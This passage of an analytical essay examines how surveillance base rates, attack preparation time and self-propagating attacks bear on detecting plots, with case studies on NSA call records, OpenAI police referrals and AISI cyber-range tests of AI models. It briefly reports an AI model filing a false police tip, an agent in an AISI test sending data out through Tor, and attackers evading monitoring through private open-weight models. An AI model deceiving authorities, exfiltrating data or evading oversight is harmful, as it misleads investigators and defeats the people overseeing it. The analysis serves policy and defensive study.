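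The best second test therefore draws on a different kind of evidence. A conversation with a suspect's employer might reveal a harmless explanation that no database contains. It costs far more than a database search, but the authorities would need it for 100,000 people instead of 100 million. Whether even that is practical depends on the expense of each follow-up and on how much it harms an innocent person when the police visit their employer.

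Extra tests also miss some attackers if the authorities rule out everyone who tests negative even once. The loss is small when each test catches 99% of attackers, but three tests in a row that each catch 80% would leave only about 51 of the 100 attackers under suspicion.

### Can many ordinary watchers get around the base rate?

More watchers produce more false positives as well as more detections. Suppose everyone in the country has the same number of watchers around them, each with a 1% chance of noticing a real plot and a one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly reporting any given innocent person. With 300 watchers around each person, the police hear about 95 of the 100 attackers and about 300,000 innocent people. With 1,000 watchers, they hear about nearly all the attackers but also about a million innocent people. The additional 700 watchers per person therefore add about five attackers and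 700,000 innocent people to those reported.

The police can do much better if they wait for several reports about the same person before investigating. Over a lifetime of being watched by 1,000 independent watchers, an attacker attracts ten reports on average, while an innocent person attracts an average of 0.01. If the police investigate only people with at least three reports, they find more than 99 of the attackers, along with about 17 innocent people.

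On these assumptions, requiring a large majority solves the base-rate problem almost entirely. But this depends on the watchers making mistakes independently. An innocent man who keeps odd hours and carries strange packages may look suspicious to all his neighbours, and one rumour can produce a dozen reports. The police also need to recognize that the reports concern the same person, which is difficult if one went to a school, another to a company and a third to a police force in a different city. Waiting for a third report also leaves less time to catch an attacker during preparation.

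### Starting from a known suspect

Searching a whole population for unknown attackers is very different from following up a known one. Suppose the police have identified a plotter who has 200 contacts, one of whom is an accomplice. If the police apply the original test to the contacts, it has a 99% chance of flagging the accomplice and will wrongly flag 0.2 people on average. A flagged contact therefore has about an 83% chance of being the accomplice. The test is no more accurate than when the police ran it on the whole country, but the contacts are 5,000 times as likely to be attackers.

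The advantage shrinks as the search moves outwards. If each of the 200 contacts has 200 contacts of their own, the next ring could contain 40,000 people. The test would wrongly flag about 40 of them, so if the ring contained two more accomplices, only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

The best argument for bulk collection is that nobody knows today whose records will matter next year, and investigators can trace a suspect's past contacts only if someone has kept the records. This argument does not require that a computer be able to pick terrorists out of a crowd. It seems sound, but the value of collecting everyone's records still depends on how often they contain something that investigators could not get another way, for example by asking a telephone company for one suspect's calls.

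Tracing cannot find an attacker who has no link to anyone under suspicion, and many lone attackers have no such link. To find them, the authorities could search a smaller population. If half of the 100 attackers belonged to a group of 100,000 people with access to a certain kind of laboratory, testing only that group would flag about 50 attackers and 100 innocent people, so one flag in three would be right. The search would miss the other 50 attackers. It would therefore be useful against attacks with weapons that few people can make, but would do little against knife attacks.

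### Two American searches of telephone records

In the best-documented test of bulk collection, which began in secret, certain American telephone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) nearly all their call records. They did so under a court order that came up for renewal about every 90 days. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts started from numbers they already suspected and looked for contacts, rather than scoring the whole population for signs of terrorism.

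The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, examined the programme after Edward Snowden's disclosures. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), its chairman told the House Judiciary Committee that the board's task was to ensure that counterterrorism is balanced with privacy and civil liberties. The board had access to classified briefings, which matters because intelligence agencies often say that their successes are secret.

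The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It knew of only one case in seven years where the programme had helped to identify a terrorist, and it thought that law enforcement would have found the suspect anyway (Perez, 2014). It also concluded that the programme had never directly contributed to discovering a previously unknown plot (quoted by Free Government Information). The board recommended ending the programme, although two of its members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented.

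The programme seems to have added little because investigators had other ways to learn the same things. This weakens the argument that tracing requires everyone's records, at least for telephone calls. The finding is sometimes taken as proof that the base rate defeats mass surveillance, but it doesn't quite show that, because the analysts started from suspicious numbers and so had already avoided the worst of the base-rate problem.

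Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Under the new law, the companies kept the records, and the NSA asked for those connected with particular targets. It still received an enormous number of records, because its requests also covered the calls of people the targets had been in contact with. In 2018 the government collected more than 434 million call records from 11 targets, according to the trade magazine FCW, though some were duplicates. That is about 39 million records per target. Each record is of a call, not a person, so the total does not mean that the NSA investigated millions of people for each target. It does show how quickly tracing can spread beyond a suspect's own circle.

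The replacement produced very little. According to material PCLOB published in 2020, it cost over $100 million in three years and led to 15 intelligence reports. The FBI found these largely redundant and received unique information in only two instances. That is nearly $7 million per report and about $50 million per piece of unique information. The NSA also had problems with inaccurate data, which came back after it tried to fix them, and the programme was dormant by the time PCLOB reported.

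According to the board's material, the low yield is partly due to changes in technology since the first programme began, and nobody should expect call records to produce as many reports as the content of messages. The two programmes are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of large-scale collection, such as reading the messages of foreign suspects, where investigators may have no substitute. They also cannot show how many plotters avoided the telephone for fear of surveillance. Avoiding it may make it harder for an attacker to work with accomplices, but it also makes the attacker harder to find in the records.

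### AI companies that report their users

People now describe their plans, fantasies and grievances to chatbots, and the companies that run the chatbots can search the conversations. A user may state an intention outright, which call records would not show. But the searches also cover a very large number of innocent people, many of whom write crime novels, play violent games, study terrorism or say terrible things in anger.

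OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company searches for harmful activity. Automated tools flag possible signs of it, and trained reviewers read what was flagged along with the surrounding conversation. The company investigates a limited number of cases further and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. It notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. A user does not have to name a target, a weapon and a date to meet this standard.

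This is a series of tests, like the two in the table, but the later ones use mostly the same evidence as the first. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation will often see that the text the software flagged as a threat is part of a novel. But neither the reviewer nor the software can tell whether the user owns a gun unless the user mentions it. The police can find out, so a referral adds the different kind of evidence that a second test needs.

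OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. Software with a 0.1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of them. The reviewers must therefore be discarding nearly everything that is not urgent, or the software must be much more selective than that, and probably both.

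OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots. It has not said how many led to an arrest, how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out either error rate in the base-rate formula. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to particular measures.

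In individual cases, a referral can lead the police to a real threat. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her and that she had saved many of his messages. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

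The woman's screenshots served as an independent test because they came from a different source, and a man who was only writing fiction would not have been sending threats to a real person. The case also differs from a search for an unknown mass murderer because the likely victim already knew whom to fear and might have gone to the police herself, though perhaps too late.

A case in Brazil is less clear. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who, they alleged, had discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI about him, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The records in the Florida case also lacked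 the replies. The missing replies could matter a good deal, because a threat may read very differently if the chatbot had just proposed a scene for a story.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the farmer is guilty, but if he is innocent, he lost nearly two months of freedom to a false positive. Some such mistakes are unavoidable. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), expected stricter reporting to flag more users wrongly. He compared it to automated searches for child sexual abuse images that flagged parents who had photographed their children in the bath.

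### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

Leyton-Brown spoke after a case in which OpenAI had erred in the other direction. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed news reports that it had flagged the attacker months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the events in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, the company's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both banning it and referring it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning".

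Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. Later lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to do so, which the company denies, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. British Columbia has also sued. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give it the attacker's chat history. Without that history, it is harder for outsiders to judge how clear the warning was in June.

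After the ban, the attacker continued the conversations through a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after the police released the attacker's name. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) found that conversations about firearms ran from June 2025 to February 2026. The detection window was therefore about eight months long, and a watcher had noticed something near its start.

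People read the attacker's file and discussed it, so this was not the failure that the base-rate calculation predicts most directly, in which a real attacker's file lies unread among 100,000 others. But the base rate may help explain their decision. A company that sees a great many violent fantasies, nearly all of them harmless, will set a high threshold for calling the police, and some real attackers will fall below it.

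The police had their own information from several visits to the attacker's home over mental health concerns. Neither those visits nor the flagged conversations would have identified a future mass murderer, since both are far more common than mass murder. Together they would have been stronger evidence than either alone, but nobody combined them. No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Officers might have found grounds to search the house, or they might have made one more visit and left.

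O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its present rules, but that is easier to say now that the account's owner is known to have killed people. To judge the new rules, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI would also have referred under them, and how many of those belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

### Cheaper reading, but more to read

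AI could greatly reduce the work of follow-up. If an AI model read the file of everyone the first test flagged, dismissed 99% of the 100,000 innocent people and kept 95% of the attackers, about 1,000 innocent people and 94 attackers would remain. Human investigators could get through those files in about 11,000 hours, a year's work for six or seven people instead of 600. They could also start with the most urgent cases instead of working in random order, which would help them reach someone planning an attack for next month in time.

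These figures assume that the model uses information the first test lacked. If it reads the same conversation as the software that raised the flag, both may wrongly flag a realistic piece of fiction. A model that can also check purchases, travel and earlier police reports would be a better second test, but it would need access to much more of people's private lives.

Better software can reduce false positives in some fields. OpenAI's new tool for finding images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests by its partners but found just as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each flag was therefore nearly twice as likely to be right. False positives are harder to reduce for violence, because a threat in a conversation is evidence of a future act that may never happen,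 whereas a reviewer can usually see from an image whether it shows abuse. Developers also have far fewer examples of mass attackers' conversations to learn from.

Software that reads conversations cheaply also encourages companies and governments to monitor more of them. Nobody could afford to pay people to read hundreds of millions of private conversations, but software can search them all. If 100 million users each had 500 conversations a year, and the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000, it would flag about 500,000 innocent people every year. Halving the error rate would not reduce that number if the software monitored twice as many conversations.

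AI systems can also send in false reports. Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false tip through a form on a police website for unsolved murders. A spam filter stopped it before it reached detectives. One such tip does little harm, but software can easily write thousands, and an attacker could use it to hide a genuine warning among them. Stricter filters would save detectives time, but they might also discard a true report that looked machine-made.

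Attackers have more reason than innocent users to evade this monitoring. Once they know that a company reads conversations and calls the police, careful attackers will stop confiding in its chatbot or will run a downloaded model instead. The software would then catch a smaller share of attackers, while novelists and angry teenagers would continue to trigger false positives. The attackers it still caught would mostly be impulsive or careless. Catching them is worthwhile, since many ordinary killers are like that, but a team planning a catastrophe over several years would have more reason to be careful and more time to learn how.

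## How long does preparation take, and is AI shortening it?

A team that spends years preparing an attack has time to learn caution, but its neighbours, suppliers and recruits also have years to notice something. If AI helped the same team finish in a month, most of those chances to notice would disappear, even if everyone watching stayed as alert as before.

### A constant chance of discovery each day

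The simplest model assumes that watchers are equally likely to discover the plot on any day of the preparation phase. If λ is the daily chance of discovery (strictly a rate, which is almost the same thing when it is small) and T is the number of days the attacker needs, then

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−λT)

If watchers have a 1% chance of discovering a plot each day, they discover 97% of plots that take a year to prepare, 26% of those that take 30 days and 3% of those that take three days. Biologists use the same kind of formula for the chance that a flock detects a predator, with the length of the predator's approach in place of the length of the preparation.

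To discover 97% of the 30-day plots, defenders would need about 12 times the daily chance of discovering each one, because those plots are about a twelfth as long. For three-day plots, they would need about 120 times the daily chance, which means discovering most plots on the day they begin.

Smaller reductions in preparation time are harmful too. Cutting it from a year to six months lowers the discovery rate only from 97% to 84%, but the share of plots that escape discovery rises from 2.6% to 16%, so about six times as many attacks go ahead.

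Interdiction also takes time, because the police may need days to judge a report, find the people involved and get a warrant. If responding takes R days, a discovery in the last R days comes too late, and the detection window lasts only T − R days:

chance of interdiction = 1 − e^(−λ(T − R)), or zero if T is no longer than R

With λ still at 1% a day, the results are:

| Length of preparation | Instant response | 7-day response | 21-day response |
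|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 90 days | 59% | 56% | 50% |
| 30 days | 26% | 21% | 9% |
| 3 days | 3% | 0% | 0% |

A slow response matters little against a year-long plot, but it can use up most of the warning time for a short one. Against a ten-day plot, cutting the response from seven days to one would nearly triple the chance of interdiction, from 3% to 9%. If the police need a week to respond, the daily chance of discovery must be about 16 times as high, instead of 12, to restore the original 97% chance of interdiction against 30-day plots. Better detection doesn't help against three-day plots unless the response takes less than three days.

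### How long have terrorists taken?

Smith, Damphousse and Roberts (2006), in *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents*, looked for patterns in when and where terrorists prepare. In 2008 the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, published an account of such work, which began with 60 American cases from the previous 25 years. The planning cycle averaged 92 days for international terrorists and 14 days for environmental extremists. If watchers had a 1% chance of discovering a plot each day, they would discover 60% of plots that lasted 92 days and 13% of those that lasted 14.

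The international average comes from only ten incidents, and a few very long plots raise it, including a plan against New York landmarks that took several years. So the typical international plot probably took less than 92 days.

The same research shows that the chance of discovery is unlikely to be constant, because terrorists did much of their visible preparation shortly before the attack:

| Type of group | Known preparatory acts in the last week | In the last 30 days |
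|---|---|---|
| International | 21% | 55% |
| Right-wing | 44% | 67% |
| Environmental | 80% | 95% |
| Left-wing (only eight acts) | 88% | 88% |
| **All groups** | **48%** | **72%** |

A slow response therefore does more harm than the simple model suggests. The international groups committed about nine known preparatory acts per attack, and the environmental groups about three. If the police need a week to respond, the number of acts that come early enough to be useful is, on average, about seven per international attack and 0.5 per environmental attack. If each act has an independent 5% chance of leading to a report, the police could stop 31% of the international attacks and 3% of the environmental ones.

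Attackers can also make themselves harder to discover. Terrorists in these cases did most of their preparation near home, but they travelled an average of 429 miles to commit robberies, burglaries and thefts. According to the National Institute of Justice, they did so to avoid drawing attention to the group's location and its choice of target.

These are old figures from a small number of cases, and they cover only the acts that investigators later learned about.

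### Aum Shinrikyo's five years

Some attackers have taken far longer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had by most accounts been working on biological or chemical weapons for about five years when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. It had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto the previous June.

If the authorities had had a 1% chance each day of discovering Aum's work and stopping it, the cult's chance of lasting five years would have been less than one in 80 million. The real daily chance must have been much lower. A daily chance of about 0.04% would have given the cult even odds of lasting that long. Aum is a single case, and it is unrepresentative because people study it for the authorities' failure. But it shows that a long preparation gives little protection if nobody acts on the signs.

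*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row, to examine how it tried to make its weapons and why it had so much difficulty. The cult managed to use chemical weapons, but its biological programme failed, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts. Danzig's explanation, in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), is that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Written advice, whether from a textbook or an AI model, is probably worst at supplying that feel.

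### Intruders inside computer networks

Companies that investigate computer network break-ins measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder was inside before anyone noticed. Most of a ransomware gang's dwell time is preparation for locking up the victim's data and demanding payment. Spies do harm as soon as they start copying files, so their dwell time includes part of the attack phase.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. If the daily chance of discovery were constant, a median of 14 days would imply a chance of about 5%, and a median of 122 days about 0.6%. After a month, 23% of intruders would still be undiscovered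 at the first rate, compared with 84% at the second.

Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring. Some stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intrusion, they could no longer tell how the intruder got in.

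These figures come from a company that sells security services, and they describe its clients, who may not be typical. They also omit intruders who were never found. A short dwell time doesn't always mean that defenders are watching well, because a ransomware gang ends its own dwell time by sending a demand. A better measure of how well defenders detect intruders is the share of organizations that found the first evidence themselves, which rose from 43% to 52%.

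Kutscher also describes a window for detecting intruders that has almost closed. Some criminals specialize in breaking into networks, then hand their access to another group, which does the serious damage. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the hand-off was more than eight hours, so a security team that noticed a minor infection could often remove it before the second group arrived. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A human team cannot respond in 22 seconds, but it may still have time to act before the second group finishes.

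Criminals achieved this mainly by organizing their work better. Kutscher reports that attackers used AI in several ways, but does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

### AI models in simulated networks

The best evidence of how AI could affect preparation times comes from tests, and the results have changed quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt,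 compared with 16 for the next-best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported results in May for a newer version of the same model. The latest results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Reported | Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
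|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| July 2026, updated in August | The two most reliable closed models | 6 and 7 |
| July 2026, updated in August | Kimi K3 | 1 |

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, but it does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend. Only six of the tasks behind these estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, so the figures for the newest models are very uncertain.

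This is better evidence about skill than about speed. The 20 hours is an estimate of human effort, and AISI scored the models on the steps they completed, not how fast they were. An attacker who no longer needs an expert may save much more than 20 hours, because finding and recruiting one can take weeks.

The simulated network was also an easy target. The models began with access to it, and its designers had built in a route for an attacker to follow. It had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. However, OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

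*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models in more realistic networks. The models completed a fair number of the attacks, but they often failed at long sequences of steps and left warning signs. They also triggered honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Leaving more warning signs makes an attacker easier to find, which can cancel out a gain in speed. If an AI agent works 20 times as fast as a human intruder and leaves 20 times as many warning signs per hour, it is as likely as the human to set off an alarm before it finishes. The defenders would then have minutes to respond instead of hours, so a human team might still be too late.

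### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI made much less difference in the largest published trial of laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Participants had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

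The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean that AI lowered success, to 2.6.

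People who had AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those who didn't, but Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed for the other tasks or for the core sequence as a whole. A saving of that size would matter little to watchers. If they have a 1% chance of discovering the preparation each day, shortening it from eight weeks by six days lowers the total chance of discovery from 43% to 39%.

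The trial provides the least evidence about the steps that outsiders would be most likely to notice, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose from materials already in stock. Nobody had to order anything suspicious or find premises. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right materials about as often as the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells, which fits Danzig's remark about hands-on feel.

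Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people have become more used to working with them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. I would rely on it more to identify which parts of the work are hard than to estimate how much a current model would help.

### Steps that thinking can speed up

Dividing preparation into thinking and physical work helps explain the contrast between the two kinds of test. An AI model can speed up reading, planning, programming and working out why an experiment failed, but it can't make cells divide faster or a parcel arrive sooner.

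Suppose a plot takes a year, with 200 days of thinking followed by 165 days of physical work, and AI makes the thinking ten times as fast. The plot now takes 185 days. Even infinitely fast thinking could not reduce it below 165. How much this helps the attacker depends on which part of the work watchers can see:

| Where the plot is visible | Daily chance during thinking | Daily chance during physical work | Discovered before AI | Discovered with AI |
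|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally throughout | 1% | 1% | 97% | 84% |
| Mostly in the physical work | 0.1% | 2% | 97% | 96% |
| Mostly in the thinking | 1.5% | 0.3% | 97% | 55% |

These daily chances are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. If suppliers and neighbours are the most likely to notice the preparation, AI barely helps the attacker avoid detection, even though it nearly halves the preparation time. AI helps most if the thinking used to be the conspicuous part, because the attacker had to question experts, take courses or recruit a specialist.

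Defenders can therefore offset some of AI's effect by watching the physical steps more closely. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody would need to own a synthesis machine. He also suggests background checks and monitoring for the staff of some biological laboratories. These measures remain useful no matter how quickly an attacker can think, as long as the attacker needs the materials or the laboratory.

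AI can still shorten physical work by preventing mistakes. In the biology trial, people with AI needed fewer attempts to grow cells, and each failed attempt can add days or weeks. But even a perfect first attempt takes as long as the cells need to grow.

An attack on computers involves almost no physical work, so its preparation time has almost no lower limit. AI will probably shorten preparation first and most for these attacks. Defenders can also respond fastest to them, because they can disconnect a machine in seconds if they, or their software, have permission.

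### Can AI speed up the watchers as well?

If AI helps both sides equally, the attacker may gain nothing. If a plot takes 60 days and defenders need ten days to respond, they must discover it within the first 50 days. With a 2% daily chance of discovery, they have a 63% chance of stopping it. If AI makes the plot and the response five times as fast and discovery five times as likely each day, the chance is still 63%. But if the response still takes ten days, perhaps because a judge has to approve a search, defenders have only two days to discover the plot, and their chance of stopping it falls to 18%.

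People can respond very quickly where they expect trouble. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes. AISI owned the system and already had staff responsible for it. Defenders rarely have these advantages when attackers prepare in a rented house.

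Defenders can also use AI before anyone attacks. In a two-week exercise, AISI's staff used several leading models to search their own research platform for weaknesses. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Repairs like these give attackers more work, which may lengthen their preparation.

If Barak is right about detection, planning with a company's chatbot could make the thinking phase of an attack more visible than ever, because the company can search the attacker's conversations.

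That advantage disappears if the attacker runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately because its developer has published the trained parameters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can monitor users, filter their requests and ban them only while they control access to the model. Once developers publish a model, they can't withdraw it, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

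Switching to a private model can help an attacker avoid discovery as much as preparing faster does. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of discovering a plot each day, and half of that chance comes from company logs. An attacker who switches to a private model cuts the daily chance to 0.5%. Over a year of preparation, the share of plots that escape discovery rises from 2.6% to 16%, the same as if the attacker had halved the preparation time. An attacker who does both escapes discovery 40% of the time.

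Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so an attacker who uses one for privacy gets less help. The gap is shrinking, at least in cyberattacks. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models are also cheaper to run. One attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

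Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. It came out about three months after UK AISI first saw any model complete the attack. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish its weights later the same month. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The gap gives defenders a few months to use the strongest models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally strong models in private. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

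Using a model privately still leaves some traces. A large model needs expensive hardware, and buying or renting that hardware leaves records, although many harmless customers leave the same ones. Anyone making a pathogen must also obtain materials and work with them somewhere, so suppliers and colleagues may notice. But someone attacking computers can prepare almost entirely in private, and the first trace visible to others may be inside the victim's network.

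## Which attacks cannot be outnumbered once released?

When an attacker prepares in private and strikes without warning, defenders can only resist the attack itself. How much their numbers help then depends on whether the attack keeps growing. A bomb does most of its harm at once, so rescuers who arrive an hour late face about as many wounded people as there were at the start. A self-propagating attack uses an agent that makes more of itself after release, such as a contagious pathogen or a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders who respond late to such an attack have more infected people or machines to deal with than they would have had earlier.

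### A growing attack against a fixed capacity

Suppose the number of cases doubles every three days, and the defenders can remove 1,000 cases a day by isolating patients or cleaning infected machines. Let I be the number of cases, c the number removed each day, and g the growth rate, which is ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day. Then

dI/dt = gI − c

The outbreak shrinks only while gI is smaller than c, which means while there are fewer than c/g cases, or about 4,300. If nobody responds, a single case grows to that number in about 36 days. The date on which the defenders begin therefore matters enormously:

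| Response begins | Cases by then | Result of removing 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 1,024 | No cases left after about a day |
| Day 36 | 4,096 | No cases left after about 13 days |
| Day 39 | 8,192 | About 4 million cases after another 30 days |

A hundred times as many defenders could remove 100,000 cases a day and would control any outbreak below about 430,000 cases. But an outbreak that doubles every three days grows a hundredfold in 20 days, so the added defenders gain only 20 days. If a bombing leaves a fixed number of wounded, a hundred times as many rescuers could do the work in about a hundredth of the time.

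Slowing the outbreak gains more time than adding defenders. If cases double every six days instead of three, the original defenders can control up to about 8,700 cases, and the outbreak takes 78 days to reach their limit instead of 36.

The model assumes that defenders can find every case and that their capacity never changes. The first assumption overstates what defenders can do, because finding cases is often the hardest part. The second may understate it, because defenders who started on day 39 would end the outbreak in about six days if they could double their capacity every two days. To do that, they would need a supply of trained people, tests or software that could grow faster than the attack.

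### Bombs, simultaneous strikes and nuclear weapons

Several bombs at once can overwhelm defenders who could cope with one. Suppose each city's hospitals can treat 300 badly wounded people at a time, and ten bombs wound 100 people each. Hospitals can treat everyone immediately if each bomb goes off in a different city, but 700 people have to wait if all ten go off in the same one. The wounded then exceed that city's capacity, as in the outbreak, but their number does not keep doubling, so ambulances from elsewhere still help in proportion to how many come.

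Ten bombs also take more work to prepare than one. A self-propagating attack can spare the attacker that extra work, because the agent multiplies after release. It can therefore be harder to catch during preparation than other attacks of the same size, as well as harder to stop after release.

A nuclear weapon does far more harm than an ordinary bomb, and fire and fallout extend that harm, but they eventually die down. The greater danger of escalation comes from people, because one explosion can lead to many if a government retaliates or blames the wrong country. Leaders can in principle stop this escalation by deciding not to fire, although they may have only minutes to decide. More weapons on the defenders' side might deter the first strike, but once an exchange begins, they can make it larger.

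Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, points out that COVID-19 killed more people than any nuclear device has. He attributes the absence of nuclear terrorism mainly to countries working together to keep weapons and fissile material out of terrorists' reach. So a large majority of states seems to have protected people from nuclear terrorists by acting before any attack.

### When the defenders are also the hosts

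A larger population has more doctors and laboratories, but it also gives a pathogen more people to infect. If cases doubled every three days, one case could become a million in about 60 days and a billion in about 90. A population a thousand times as large would take only 30 days longer to infect, and might lose a thousand times as many people. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect, so both outbreaks would take somewhat longer. Illness also reduces the number of defenders, and nurses are among the people most exposed.

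Computer worms can also spread faster when there are more hosts to infect. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) analysed the Code Red worm of 2001, which searched at random for vulnerable web servers. The more such servers there were, the sooner each copy found one. Early in the July outbreak, each infected server found about 1.8 others per hour. When the worm became active again on 1 August, the rate was about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues concluded that people had fixed more than half of the vulnerable systems by then. Each repair protected one server and slowed the worm's spread to the others.

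They expected worm writers to pay most attention to software that is both widely used and very uniform. If a million machines share a flaw, one worm could infect them all. If the machines ran several different programs, a worm that exploited one flaw would reach fewer of them and would probably spread more slowly.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began infecting servers that ran certain Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its growth from traffic that arrived at monitored networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected addresses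 and thought the true number was higher.

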